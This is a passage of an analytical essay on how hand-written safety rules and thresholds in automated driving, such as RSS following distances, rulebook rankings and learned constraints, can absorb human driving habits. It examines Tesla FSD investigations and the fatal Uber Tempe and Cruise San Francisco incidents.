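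It isn't clear how many of these behaviors are inherited habits. Many people drive straight on from a turning lane when they notice their mistake late, but very few stop at a red light and then drive into crossing traffic. A network that does this might have learned to set off when the cars beside it do, or it might have misread the signal. Some drivers complained that the car didn't detect or display the correct signal.

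The violations show that the complete system didn't always keep the car within traffic law. They don't establish whether a rule layer failed, because Tesla hasn't disclosed what internal checks FSD runs. If FSD has a hand-written rule against crossing on red, the rule either received wrong information or was overridden. If it has no such rule, the incidents illustrate what can happen without one, but they aren't evidence of how well rules contain a learned planner.

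The driver is the only safeguard that NHTSA describes in detail. FSD is a Level 2 system, so the driver remains responsible for obeying the law. NHTSA is investigating whether drivers have enough warning and time to intervene. In some reports, the car changed into an oncoming lane with little notice.

Tesla's answers to NHTSA could settle part of the question about internal checks. NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from manufacturers and 4 media reports by 3 December 2025, when it sent Tesla *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). For each crash, it asked for a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation and includes how the system classified the traffic signal, whether that was accurate, and what the car planned to do. If the software recognised a red light and still planned to go, the fault lay in planning and no check stopped it. Even a perfect red-light rule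 would have let the car through if the software had detected a green light that wasn't there.

NHTSA also asked how the system is designed and how many miles people drive with it engaged. Calculating a violation rate from the reports requires that mileage, and the rate would be only a lower bound because most drivers don't file a complaint when their car breaks a traffic rule.

The investigation has moved slowly. According to Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), a Chinese-language column from 2 September, Tesla obtained an extension to 23 February 2026 because it had to review about 8,313 records by hand. The case was then still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of NHTSA's process, and had not led to a recall. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, whose timeline runs past mid-October, lists no upgrade. Sina also reports that investigators blamed the system's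 decisions rather than its cameras for the cars that moved off after stopping, but NHTSA's opening document doesn't draw that conclusion.

The public may never see the most useful evidence, because Tesla can ask for its answers to be kept confidential. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents online from a separate investigation of FSD in poor visibility were either fully redacted or contained redaction requests. In November, Hill and Parkinson's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (2026) raised the same problem about federal crash records.

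Speeding is a more convincing example of a human habit in FSD, although it may be intentional. According to release notes quoted by The Autopian, FSD determines its speed from "a mix of driver profile, speed limit, and surrounding traffic". On that description, the car can exceed the limit when the other factors outweigh it. This is consistent with a journalist's own test in Larry's World's *Tesla's FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed*, where only the slowest mode, "Sloth", kept to the limit and "Standard" drove roughly 5 to 10 mph above it. In October 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla for information about the faster "Mad Max" mode (Claims Journal, 2025).

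A distance rule would permit all of this speeding if the gaps were long enough. It would also permit the school-zone speeding alleged in a petition about Tesla's Robotaxis, which NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) summarises. The file contains four incidents, three of them from social media videos, and no crashes. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) puts the deadline for deciding whether to investigate at about 21 January 2027. These cars have no driver to correct their speed, so any limit has to come from Tesla's software or its remote staff.

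## How human habits enter through the rules' thresholds

With the parameters used so far, RSS requires 56.5 m between two cars at 20 m/s, so the rule layer forbids the learned preference for 24 m. Those parameters include a response time ρ of 1 s and a guaranteed braking rate b_min of 4 m/s². An engineer could also defend 0.5 s and 6 m/s², because software can respond faster than a person and most cars can brake harder than 4 m/s² on a dry road. The formula then gives

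d_min = 10 + 0.25 + 21²/12 − 20²/16 = 10 + 0.25 + 36.75 − 25 = 22.0 m.

Changing two numbers in the rule was enough to make the rule layer permit the 24 m gap, as the relocation claim predicts. The formula, its proof and the learned style cost are the same as before.

### Which parameters matter most

The table changes the original parameters one at a time, and then the two together.

| Change | Minimum gap at 20 m/s | Reduction |
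|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5 m | – |
| Our car's guaranteed braking: 6 instead of 4 m/s² | 36.3 m | 20.2 m |
| Response time: 0.5 instead of 1 s | 40.4 m | 16.1 m |
| Acceleration while responding: 0 instead of 2 m/s² | 45.0 m | 11.5 m |
| Front car's hardest braking: 6 instead of 8 m/s² | 48.2 m | 8.3 m |
| Braking of 6 m/s² and a response time of 0.5 s | 22.0 m | 34.5 m |

Our own car's braking makes the biggest difference, but neither harder braking nor a faster response would be enough on its own to permit 24 m. With a one-second response, the minimum would be 26.3 m even if our car could brake as hard as the one ahead. With braking at 4 m/s², it would be 25 m even if our car responded instantly.

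Suppose engineers choose the shorter distance, but the car actually needs 1 s to respond and brakes at only 4 m/s². If it is following at 22 m and the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², it hits that car at 13.6 m/s (49 km/h). If it had been following at 56.5 m, it would have stopped in time.

### Who chooses the numbers

Developers are largely free to choose the values. Hasuo writes that they depend on traffic laws, regional customs and vehicle specifications. IEEE 2846, a technical standard from 2022, lists the kinds of assumption that a safety model must make about other road users, such as how hard the car ahead may brake. The assumptions must be "reasonably foreseeable", but the standard does not specify numerical values for them.

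Intel's *Parameter Discussion* explains how the company chose default values for its RSS software library. The braking rates of 4 and 8 m/s² come from a German driving-school rule of thumb. Intel assumes that human drivers respond in 2 s, but gives the automated car 1 s so that the rule is "not too restrictive". It also allows for acceleration of 3.5 m/s² during the response time. With these defaults, the minimum gap is 65.8 m when both cars are travelling at 20 m/s. Intel notes that modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s², and using that value for the front car would raise the minimum to 74.1 m.

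Intel then compares the formula with what drivers do. German drivers customarily keep a gap in metres equal to half their speed in km/h, which is 25 m at 50 km/h. At the same speed, with a two-second response time, RSS requires about 40 m if the car doesn't accelerate while responding, and about 80 m if it accelerates at 4 m/s². Intel concludes that the parameters may need adjusting "to allow reasonable driving". At 72 km/h, the speed in our example, the German custom gives 36 m, but RSS permits a 24 m gap with the more optimistic parameters.

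Normal traffic shaped the sideways parameters even more directly. Intel assumed lanes 3 m wide and cars 2 m wide, which leaves half a metre between each car and the edge of its lane. It looked for values that would let two cars pass side by side. Accelerating sideways at 0.2 m/s² for two seconds, then braking at 0.8 m/s², moves a car exactly 0.5 m. In the earlier example, these same rates allowed a car to pass a cyclist with only 0.45 m to spare. They may suit two cars in marked lanes, but Intel's reasoning doesn't cover how much room a cyclist needs.

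Assuming the worst case for everything would make automated vehicles keep impractically long following distances. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* points out that a rule that allowed for a race car's braking would make every automated vehicle keep that longer distance all the time. It therefore assumes that the car ahead brakes with reasonable force, "like a human", and describes the parameters as a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness". *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) similarly argues that few people would want a car that, on flat, dry tarmac, kept the following distance needed on an icy hill. It proposes dividing driving conditions into many small regions and proving safety separately in each, which avoids a single compromise value.

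### Fitting the rule to human driving

Recordings of ordinary traffic are an obvious source for the values. *Naturalistic Driving Behavior*, from the Institute of Automated Mobility in Arizona, describes the institute's project to find representative values in US driving data. *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety*, by Huang, Elli and colleagues, presents a method for calibrating RSS on such data. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024) cites one approach that selects the parameters for the longitudinal and lateral distances from the highD motorway recordings, and another that calibrates RSS for cut-ins.

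Calibration may fit a rule to the drivers whose habits the rule is supposed to correct. For the invented drivers in the three-headway example, suppose engineers set each group's minimum to the longest headway that at least 80% of the group already keeps. Of the 100 patient drivers, 80 kept 1.4 s or more, so their minimum is 1.4 s, or 28 m at 20 m/s. Only 30 of the hurried drivers kept that much, so their minimum is 0.8 s, or 16 m. The planner trained on the hurried drivers always chose 0.8 s, and the rule calibrated on them would allow it. The rule is then no longer an independent check on the planner, because both reflect the same drivers.

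A high compliance rate would not reveal the problem, since the engineers chose the threshold to produce a high rate. A following distance can also be common and still be unsafe. *Distance-related behaviour on motorways* describes a study that UDV, the German insurers' accident research body, launched partly because accidents due to insufficient distance had increased.

How serious the circularity is depends on which parameter engineers take from the data. They can measure their own car's response time and braking on a test track, and human following distances contain no information about either. The hardest braking of the car ahead depends on other people and their cars, so observing traffic is a reasonable way to estimate it. Using such an estimate doesn't by itself copy anyone's following habit.

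Even this estimate can be too low, because ordinary traffic contains few emergencies. In the highD recordings, only 6 of 107,613 vehicles braked harder than 5 m/s², according to Wang's thesis. If engineers took 5 m/s² as the limit in our example, the minimum gap would fall from 56.5 m to 41.5 m, but cars that rarely brake hard can still do so when a child runs into the road. *SafeCast* (2025) describes a traffic-forecasting model that infers braking limits and other RSS parameters from the recent paths of surrounding vehicles, which it says makes the limits less conservative. This method could underestimate how hard a car can brake if its driver has braked only gently so far.

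Another weakness of fitting the formula to following distances is that several sets of parameters can produce the same distance. At 20 m/s, a response time of 1 s with braking at 6 m/s² requires 36.3 m, and a response time of 0.36 s with braking at 4 m/s² requires 36.0 m. Both are close to the German custom at that speed. At 30 m/s, the first set requires 60 m and the second 73 m. Engineers who fitted the formula mainly to traffic at 20 m/s could easily choose parameters that are too lax at 30 m/s.

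### The case against a stricter rule

A stricter rule requires longer gaps between cars, which reduces the number a lane can carry. If every car is 5 m long and travels at 20 m/s, a lane with gaps of 24 m carries about 2,480 cars an hour, and one with gaps of 56.5 m carries about 1,170. Ahn and Kim (2022), in *Assessment of the RSS Model Suitability using Graph Neural Network*, examined RSS with recorded traffic and concluded that it can disturb traffic flow by requiring more space than the minimum needed for safety. Intel warns that a car can't take part in dense traffic if the assumed braking rates of the two cars differ greatly.

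The stricter rule also interferes more with the learned part, because a planner that tends to leave a 24 m gap would come up against the 56.5 m minimum whenever it follows another car. Other drivers would move into the longer gap, and the car would have to drop back each time.

These drawbacks mean that the strictest rule isn't automatically the best, but they don't justify setting the threshold by human custom, because the shorter distance may carry a risk that traffic-flow figures don't measure. An engineer can accept more risk in return for better flow, but should then state that trade-off and not present the calibrated rule as proof that the car is safe.

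### How many human manoeuvres pass

Wang compared human driving with RSS in 12,380 lane changes from highD and 4,604 motorway merges from another German dataset. A lane change or merge passed if the car kept a safe distance and didn't force the driver behind to brake harder than 1.2 m/s². Wang assumed response times of 0.5 s for the automated car and 0.7 s for others, and varied the assumed braking rates.

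| Assumed braking, rear car and front car | Lane changes that pass | Merges that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 12 m/s² | 51.1% | 66.2% |
| 8 and 10 m/s² | 76.1% | 90.9% |
| 8 and 8 m/s² | 88.6% | 94.3% |

The share of lane changes that count as unsafe ranges from 11% to 49% across the rows, although the drivers are the same. The same recordings can therefore be used to argue that people drive dangerously or that they drive safely. The shares may also understate how many lane changes were unsafe. The distance formula printed in the thesis multiplies the response time by the difference between the two speeds, so the response time has no effect when the speeds are equal. When both cars travel at 20 m/s, with braking rates of 8 and 10 m/s², the formula gives 5 m, whereas counting the full distance that the rear car covers while responding would give 15 m. The accompanying text describes the latter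 calculation, so the printed formula may be a misprint.

None of the recorded manoeuvres ended in an accident. Wang takes this as a sign that RSS doesn't match the consensus among human drivers, but it is weak evidence. With braking rates of 8 and 10 m/s², about 2,960 lane changes failed the rule. By a standard calculation, the absence of crashes in that many lane changes rules out, with 95% confidence, only crash rates above roughly one in 1,000. The recordings therefore could not distinguish a safe fleet from one that crashed on one lane change in 10,000, which would be an intolerable rate.

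### Relaxing the rule on purpose

Wang's thesis relaxes RSS to produce more natural driving, and states each relaxation explicitly. The first drops the assumption that our car accelerates during its response time. Wang argues that a driver following another car normally has no reason to accelerate hard. In the running example, this shortens the required following distance by 11.5 m. Intel considered a similar change but rejected it for two reasons. The software would have to account for every acceleration, including an unintended one on a downhill slope, and if the formula became law, the car would have to keep the distance regardless of its planned motion.

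The second relaxation imitates a human inference. Drivers often look past the car ahead to the one in front of it. If the road between them is clear, the driver ahead has little reason to make an emergency stop. Wang therefore assumes that the car ahead will brake only as hard as it must to avoid the next vehicle, with a lower bound of 5 m/s² instead of the usual 10. With this change, the share of lane changes that pass rises from 76.1% to 92.1%, and the share of merges from 90.9% to 97.5%. The driving is the same, but two thirds of the lane changes that had counted as violations now pass.

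The inference fails if the driver ahead brakes for something else, such as an animal, or by mistake. Wang requires that no pedestrian or other vehicle can enter the space between the two cars ahead, and recommends the relaxation only where the software can check this with little computation, such as when merging onto a single-lane road. Wang considers the check almost intractable on a road with several lanes.

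This relaxation can also take the formula outside the range where it is valid. If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s and ours can brake at 8 m/s² but the front car at only 5 m/s², the formula gives a minimum gap of zero. With a response time of 0.5 s, our car actually needs about 1.7 m, because it gets closer to the front car before its harder braking takes effect. The error is small here, but a rule that accepts a 2 m gap would permit practically every human following habit.

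A third relaxation relies on better information. When the view onto a priority road is blocked, a cautious car has to assume that a fast vehicle is about to emerge. Wang's software starts with every position and speed that a hidden vehicle could have. At each step it moves these possible vehicles forward, within assumed limits on acceleration and braking, and deletes any that should now be visible. If the car has watched both ends of the hidden stretch for long enough, it can conclude that no fast vehicle remains there. It can then go sooner without added risk, provided its sensors and the assumed limits are right.

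This thesis also uses human driving data cautiously. Wang uses the highest sideways acceleration in two sets of recordings, 7.83 m/s², to determine how fast a vehicle with priority might come round a bend. This worst case among observed drivers makes the automated car wait longer than a typical value would, but a typical value would have missed the fastest drivers.

### Learning the constraints themselves

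In a more radical approach, software learns the constraints from demonstrations, while engineers write the cost function by hand. Rezaee and Yadmellat argue that this division is often better, because a suitable cost function can be simple while a suitable limit depends on context. For example, a fixed clearance around parked cars may work on most roads but leave the planner with no solution on a narrow one.

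The method starts with a neural network that estimates how closely a driving situation and action resemble the recordings. A planner then generates 91 candidate trajectories, from 7 lateral positions and 13 speeds, and picks the best one according to a simple hand-written cost function. The software labels any parts of that trajectory that look unlike human driving as forbidden, and everything the human drivers did as permitted. A second network learns to tell the two groups apart, and the process repeats.

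The resulting planner collided in 0.5% of test cases and left the road in 0.3%. In 1.6%, it found no permitted trajectory, so a real car would have needed a fallback. The test covered single plans on one US motorway, and the other vehicles did not react. If each plan lasted five seconds and the car carried it out in full, it would collide about once every 17 minutes. Frequent replanning would probably prevent many of these collisions, but the human drivers were clearly much safer than the constraints that the software learned from them.

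The labels also limit which habits such constraints can correct. If many of the recorded drivers followed at 0.8 s, the network learns that 0.8 s is permitted. The method can exclude driving that none of the demonstrators did, and perhaps some that very few did. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, state the underlying assumption that the demonstrations show the task being performed safely. Their method assigns lower values to actions in unfamiliar states than to demonstrated actions, so the software tends to return to what experts did. This is sensible when the experts are safe, but drivers recorded in traffic may not be.

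*DRIVE* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines learned and hand-written constraints. It learns a function φ that is low when the change from one moment of driving to the next is human-like, and the planner must keep φ at or below 0.05. Hand-written limits cap speed at 13.9 m/s and acceleration at 5 m/s², and require a gap of at least 10 m to the vehicle ahead. That gap is a headway of 2 s at 5 m/s but only 0.7 s at 13.9 m/s, so it protects least at the highest permitted speed.

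Geng and colleagues report that their planner violated the learned constraint 0.0% of the time. However, they measured violations with φ, the same function the planner had to satisfy, so the result shows that the planner can stay within its learned limits but not whether those limits are safe. The training formula printed in the paper rewards low values of φ on human driving and treats the term that should balance this as a constant. Taken literally, it would be satisfied best by a φ that is zero everywhere. Such a constraint would forbid nothing, so every planner, safe or not, would have a violation rate of 0.0%.

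A better test would use a standard that the demonstrations did not influence, such as crashes in a simulator with reacting traffic, or a distance calculated from measured braking. Benchmarks can lack this independence. The second version of NAVSIM, for instance, does not penalise a planner for a violation that the human driver in the recording also committed in that scene. This allows a car to cross the centre line to pass a broken-down lorry, but it can also leave a bad habit unpenalised if the planner and the human share it.

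### Thresholds that change with the requested style

A passenger in a hurry might want different limits from one who feels carsick. In *Drive My Way*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a system that accepts instructions such as "I'm late for work". They recorded thirty people driving through twenty scenarios in a simulator and trained the system to match individual habits as well as spoken requests.

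While training to follow style requests, the software earns a safety reward when its time to collision stays above a threshold, which is lower for an aggressive style than for a conservative one. A large language model proposes the thresholds and the weights on safety, speed and comfort, within upper bounds for each style, and experts then review them. Because the threshold is part of the training reward, it does not block unsafe actions while the car is driving.

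One version kept the weights fixed and varied only the thresholds for time to collision and comfort. The full version also varied the weights. The table shows the averages in simulation.

| What varies with style | Requested style | Successful routes | Speed | Gap to the car ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds only | Aggressive | 71.0% | 7.9 m/s | 26.5 m |
| Thresholds only | Conservative | 71.1% | 7.8 m/s | 26.9 m |
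| Thresholds and weights | Aggressive | 67.4% | 7.7 m/s | 26.4 m |
| Thresholds and weights | Conservative | 71.6% | 6.2 m/s | 30.1 m |

The paper attributes the closer following in hard-braking scenes largely to the threshold. The averages suggest that the weights matter much more, since changing the thresholds alone moved the mean gap by less than half a metre. This may be because time to collision barely restricts steady following. When two cars travel at the same speed, their time to collision is infinite whether the gap is 24 m or 5 m.

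A run-time distance rule with style-dependent parameters would have a much larger effect. If an "aggressive" setting changed the response time and braking rate in RSS from the first set of values to the second, the minimum gap would drop from 56.5 m to 22.0 m. The passenger's preference would have changed a physical assumption, even though the car's brakes were no better than before. Engineers can avoid this by fixing a minimum for everyone and letting each style only add to it. Cautious passengers could then ask for 40 m, but nobody could go below the common minimum.

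### A rolling stop in the rule

A threshold in Tesla's Full Self-Driving beta software allowed a common human habit, not stopping fully at stop signs. The car could roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph (2.5 m/s) if it detected no other road users nearby and several other conditions were met. Traffic law requires a complete stop, and in early 2022 Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars in the United States to remove the feature.

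Urmson worried that a planner would learn rolling stops from human drivers. Tesla's rolling-stop feature had an explicit speed limit and a list of conditions, which suggests that engineers added it deliberately. A rule layer that enforced those conditions perfectly would still have let the car break the law. But an explicit threshold is easier to find and correct than a learned habit. Tesla disabled the feature with a software update, whereas to remove a learned rolling stop, engineers may have to change the training data, retrain the network and check that the rest of its driving hasn't become worse.

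## Missing rules, conflicting rules and wrong inputs

Engineers can correct a bad threshold by changing a number, but that doesn't help if no rule covers a hazard, two rules require opposite things, or a rule receives wrong information about the road.

### Hazards that distance formulas cover poorly

The RSS minimum gap depends on b_min, the braking rate that the car is certain to reach. Nobody knows that rate exactly on a real road, as Philip Koopman, Beth Osyk and Jack Weast argue in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*. Weast worked at Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time and supported the research, so this criticism comes from people who were trying to make RSS work.

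On a flat road, a car's maximum deceleration is the friction coefficient times the acceleration of gravity. On ice with a coefficient of 0.1, that is about 1 m/s², and a car at 20 m/s needs about 200 m to stop. On a 6% downhill slope it needs about 510 m, and on a 10% downhill slope it can't stop.

A car also can't brake as hard in a bend, because the tyres use some of their grip to turn it. Suppose the tyres can provide 5 m/s² in total on a wet road. Taking a bend with a radius of 100 m at 20 m/s uses 4 m/s², which leaves 3 m/s² for braking (since 3² + 4² = 5²). An engineer who measured 5 m/s² on a straight road and cautiously assumed 4 m/s² would still overestimate the braking available in this bend.

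The table shows some of the gaps Koopman and colleagues calculated for two cars at 25 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 s. Braking rates are in g, the acceleration of gravity (9.8 m/s²). The first column of distances is for a car on ice.

| Front car's hardest braking | Our car brakes at 0.05–0.1 g | 0.3–0.4 g | 0.6–1 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.5 g | 663.5 m | 68.2 m | 8.8 m |
| 0.7–1 g | 695.3 m | 100.1 m | 40.5 m |
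| Over 1 g | 727.2 m | 131.9 m | 72.4 m |

A rule that always allowed for ice would require a gap of about 700 m even on a dry summer day. The paper instead proposes separate proofs for small regions of driving conditions. Software selects the current region from the weather, the map and recent observations. For example, it could switch to the region for icy roads before a bridge in near-freezing weather, without any direct sign of ice.

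The proof then holds only if the software selects the right region. A car that expects good grip on both sides keeps a distance of 40.5 m, but needs 695.3 m if it is actually on ice. Koopman and colleagues argue that their method separates what engineers can prove from what they have to estimate, though they concede that it might seem to be "just shuffling uncertainty around". This separation is an advantage, but a wrong estimate can still cause a crash.

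Pedestrians are harder to write rules for than cars because they don't keep to a lane. Suppose someone standing 1 m from the car's path could step out at any moment at 1.4 m/s, reaching the path in 0.7 s. With a response time of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s², the car must be travelling at 2.6 m/s (9 km/h) or less to be sure of either stopping in time or passing first, even ignoring its length. A rule that assumed any pedestrian might step out would make the car crawl alongside every pavement. Designers therefore have to assume that most pedestrians will stay where they are, as RSS does for the person waiting at a red light.

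Parked cars pose a similar problem, because any of them could hide a child who is about to run out. Koopman and colleagues point out that traffic would be permanently gridlocked if automated cars assumed there was a child behind every parked car. RSS's fourth rule covers blocked views, and extensions such as Wang's tracking of possible hidden vehicles make it less restrictive, but someone still has to decide how likely a hidden child is. Koopman and colleagues would let the software adjust that estimate to the context, making it low in the middle of the night and very high after a ball rolls into the street. Careful people drive this way, but the software can adjust only for clues that engineers have thought of.

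RSS also deliberately leaves out some events. Hasuo gives the example of a comet that hits the car ahead and stops it instantly. The car behind would crash but would not be responsible. Koopman and colleagues list more ordinary events that break the assumptions, such as a boulder falling in front of the car ahead or a puddle wetting the brakes of the car behind. RSS covers some of these. If the car ahead slides backwards down an icy hill, for instance, the formula for oncoming traffic generally applies. Engineers have to decide which of the other events to exclude, as RSS does with the comet.

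A rule can be missing in ordinary traffic too. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, translated part of RSS into deontic logic, a formal language for obligations. Deontic logic can describe a driver who ought to give way but doesn't, whereas in the temporal logic that engineers use for shields, "always p" implies that p is true now. They derived from their translation that RSS allows a car to facilitate an accident, and concluded that RSS needs refinement. The result may depend on the translation, which they say involved subtle decisions. But if experts have to make such decisions to determine what RSS requires, two manufacturers could comply with it in different ways.

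### Ranking rules that conflict

Suppose a truck is parked in a self-driving car's lane, next to a solid line that the car may not cross. If the rule layer treats both the line and a safe clearance as hard constraints, the car cannot pass and waits until the truck leaves. Most people would check for oncoming traffic and cross the line. *Structured AI and Rulebooks*, a promotional page from the car-parts company Aptiv, gives nearly the same example and recommends doing what a safe human driver would do.

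*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how Aptiv's subsidiary nuTonomy handled conflicts between rules. In a rulebook, each rule is a function that scores how badly an outcome violates it, with zero for full compliance. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds spent above the limit. A rule about hitting people might measure the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies, so that a slow crash counts as a smaller violation than a fast one.

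The designer then ranks the rules. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. With a complete ranking, the planner compares outcomes on the top rule and moves down the list only to break ties. It never excludes an outcome, so it always has an outcome to choose.

In the truck example, suppose the clearance rule requires 1 m. The car can wait, pass within its lane with only 0.3 m of clearance, or move 0.7 m over the line and keep the full 1 m.

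| Option | Blocked by the truck | Missing clearance | Distance over the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Squeeze past | No | 0.7 m | 0 |
| Cross the line | No | 0 | 0.7 m |

If the designer ranks progress first, clearance second and not crossing the line third, the car crosses the line. If the designer swaps the last two, the car stays on its side of the line and passes with less clearance. If progress comes last, the car waits. The scene measurements are the same in all three cases, so only the ranking changes what the car does. Censi and colleagues tried the first two rankings with a stationary vehicle, and the planned paths differed in the same way.

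A ranking that works in one scene can fail in the next. Suppose another car is coming the other way. The rule against collisions ranks above all the others, so the car can't cross the line. Under the first ranking, progress outranks clearance, so the car squeezes past with 0.3 m to spare. A sensible driver would wait a few seconds for the oncoming car to pass and then cross the line. The designer could count the car as blocked only after it has waited for a while, but would then have to decide how long it must wait.

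The clearance of 1 m is also a judgement. Censi and colleagues suggest learning such distances from data, so that the car adapts to the local driving culture. They argue that this never compromises safety, even with malicious data, because the safety rules stay at the top. Their argument holds only for the harms that the top rules measure. If local drivers usually leave 0.3 m and the software adopts that as its threshold, squeezing past no longer violates any rule, and the car chooses it under all three rankings.

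A strict ranking has the opposite weakness to a weighted cost, because no gain on a lower rule can make up for a loss on a higher one. If the clearance rule ranked above the rule against crossing the line, the car would drive on the wrong side of the road for 100 m to gain one more centimetre of required clearance. Designers can avoid this by ranking rules equally and combining them in a weighted sum, but they must then choose the weights. In one of Censi and colleagues' experiments, such a weight changed the path the car took when it had to change lanes near a junction.

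In Censi and colleagues' most troubling example, giving priority to avoiding blame leads to a faster crash. A car is travelling at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles appear 12 m ahead, one in each lane, both moving towards it at 1 m/s. The planner can brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it can't avoid a crash. If all collisions count equally, the car swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more room to slow down. If avoiding at-fault collisions has priority, it stays in its own lane and hits the vehicle that is driving the wrong way, at a higher speed. Censi and colleagues say that the second ranking fully captures the concept of RSS. The crash was unavoidable only because of the experiment's braking limit, since at 7 m/s² the car could have stopped in less than 7 m.

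nuTonomy's software had about 15 rules at the time. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in about a dozen priority groups. They considered every priority below human safety open for discussion, and wanted regulators, not engineers, to settle those that affect safety and liability after a public debate. A rulebook would at least give the public something definite to debate.

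### Rules applied to the wrong scene

If the perception software describes the scene wrongly, a trajectory can satisfy every rule and still hit someone, as in the earlier case of planners and fallbacks that share one list of objects.

*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes perceptual uncertainty-aware RSS (PURSS), a version of RSS by Salay and colleagues that helps identify which perception errors matter. For any description of a scene, RSS gives a set of safe actions. A tester can work out this set from the car's own perception and again from a more accurate reference system. If the car's set contains an action that the reference set lacks, the perception error is potentially dangerous.

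With the RSS values that require a 56.5 m gap at 20 m/s, a car that measures a 50 m gap as 60 m wrongly includes following at a steady speed in its set of permitted actions. If it measures a 60 m gap as 50 m, it brakes needlessly, which is uncomfortable but adds no unsafe action to the set. If it measures a 100 m gap as 80 m, it can still hold its speed safely. A related measure, incurred severity, compares the worst harm that could result from the actions chosen under each description.

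PURSS can also account for the perception software's confidence in its estimates. Suppose the software estimates with 99% confidence that the gap is between 54 and 62 m. If the car takes only actions that would be safe at 54 m, they are safe with a probability of at least 99%, provided the stated confidence is accurate. Even then, 99% is far too low for a decision the car makes many times per minute. The position paper *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (2019) therefore proposes treating perceptual uncertainty as a performance measure with its own safety requirements, and lists factors that influence it.

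An error in distance is relatively easy to handle because engineers can add a margin, but a classification error can change which rule applies or what the software expects the object to do next. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues guard against sensing errors with redundancy, using at least two independent subsystems able to detect any object. This protects against missed objects, but in the best-known fatal crash of an automated test car, the software had detected the pedestrian almost six seconds before the impact.

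### Uber's suppressed braking in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The following timeline comes from the investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

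| Time before impact | What the software classified her as | What it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | No path, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Moving along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
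| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Two design decisions turned the wrong classifications into wrong predictions. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's previous positions. It also predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would travel along it, and that unknown objects would stay where they were. The software therefore never detected that she was walking steadily across the road. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* adds that the design did not account for jaywalkers. The software could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk, but only if it consistently classified them as a pedestrian. A rule against driving into a predicted path would not have been triggered until 1.5 s before the impact.

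The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 s before impact. Avoiding it would have required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a jerk above 5 m/s³, which Uber defined as an emergency. In an emergency, a rule suppressed braking for one second to give the software time to verify the hazard and look for another path, or the operator time to take over. Uber told investigators that it had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently for hazards that didn't exist. Such braking might be a concern because another vehicle could hit the car from behind. Rear-end crashes of this kind made up 25 of Uber's 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, although NTSB doesn't attribute any of them to false alarms.

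The operator received no alert when the suppression began, and she was looking down towards her phone. Once the one-second suppression ended, another rule allowed the software to brake hard only if this could still prevent the crash, not merely make it less severe. It was too late for that, so the software sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit the pedestrian.

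Removing these two rules alone would not have made the crash much less severe. According to the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 m away when the suppression began. If it had started braking at once, it would have hit her at about 35 mph with jerk still limited to 5 m/s³, or at about 23 mph with the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later. The bad predictions mattered far more, because the car was about 107 m away when the radar first detected her, and braking gently at 2 m/s² would have stopped it in 98 m.

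Volvo's own emergency braking could not help, because it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module could not prioritise between commands from the two systems. Here too, engineers resolved a conflict between safety functions by disabling one of them.

The NTSB named the distracted operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors. Uber had relied on the operator in emergencies that its software was not designed to handle.

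### Cruise's pull-over in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then began to pull over, as programmed, and dragged her about 6 m.

Pulling over is reasonable after a minor collision, because a car stopped in a traffic lane endangers other people. In this case, the software misidentified the crash as a side impact and did not recognise that someone was trapped under the car. In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond to a collision.

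Uber's rule kept a car from braking, and Cruise's made a stationary car move. Both rules were sensible responses to common events, but they worked badly because the software misidentified a rare event and applied them to it. A more cautious rule would keep a stationary car in place unless the software can account for everyone nearby. More cars would then block traffic after minor bumps, and the designers would have to decide how much of that to accept.

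### Whether a written error is easier to correct

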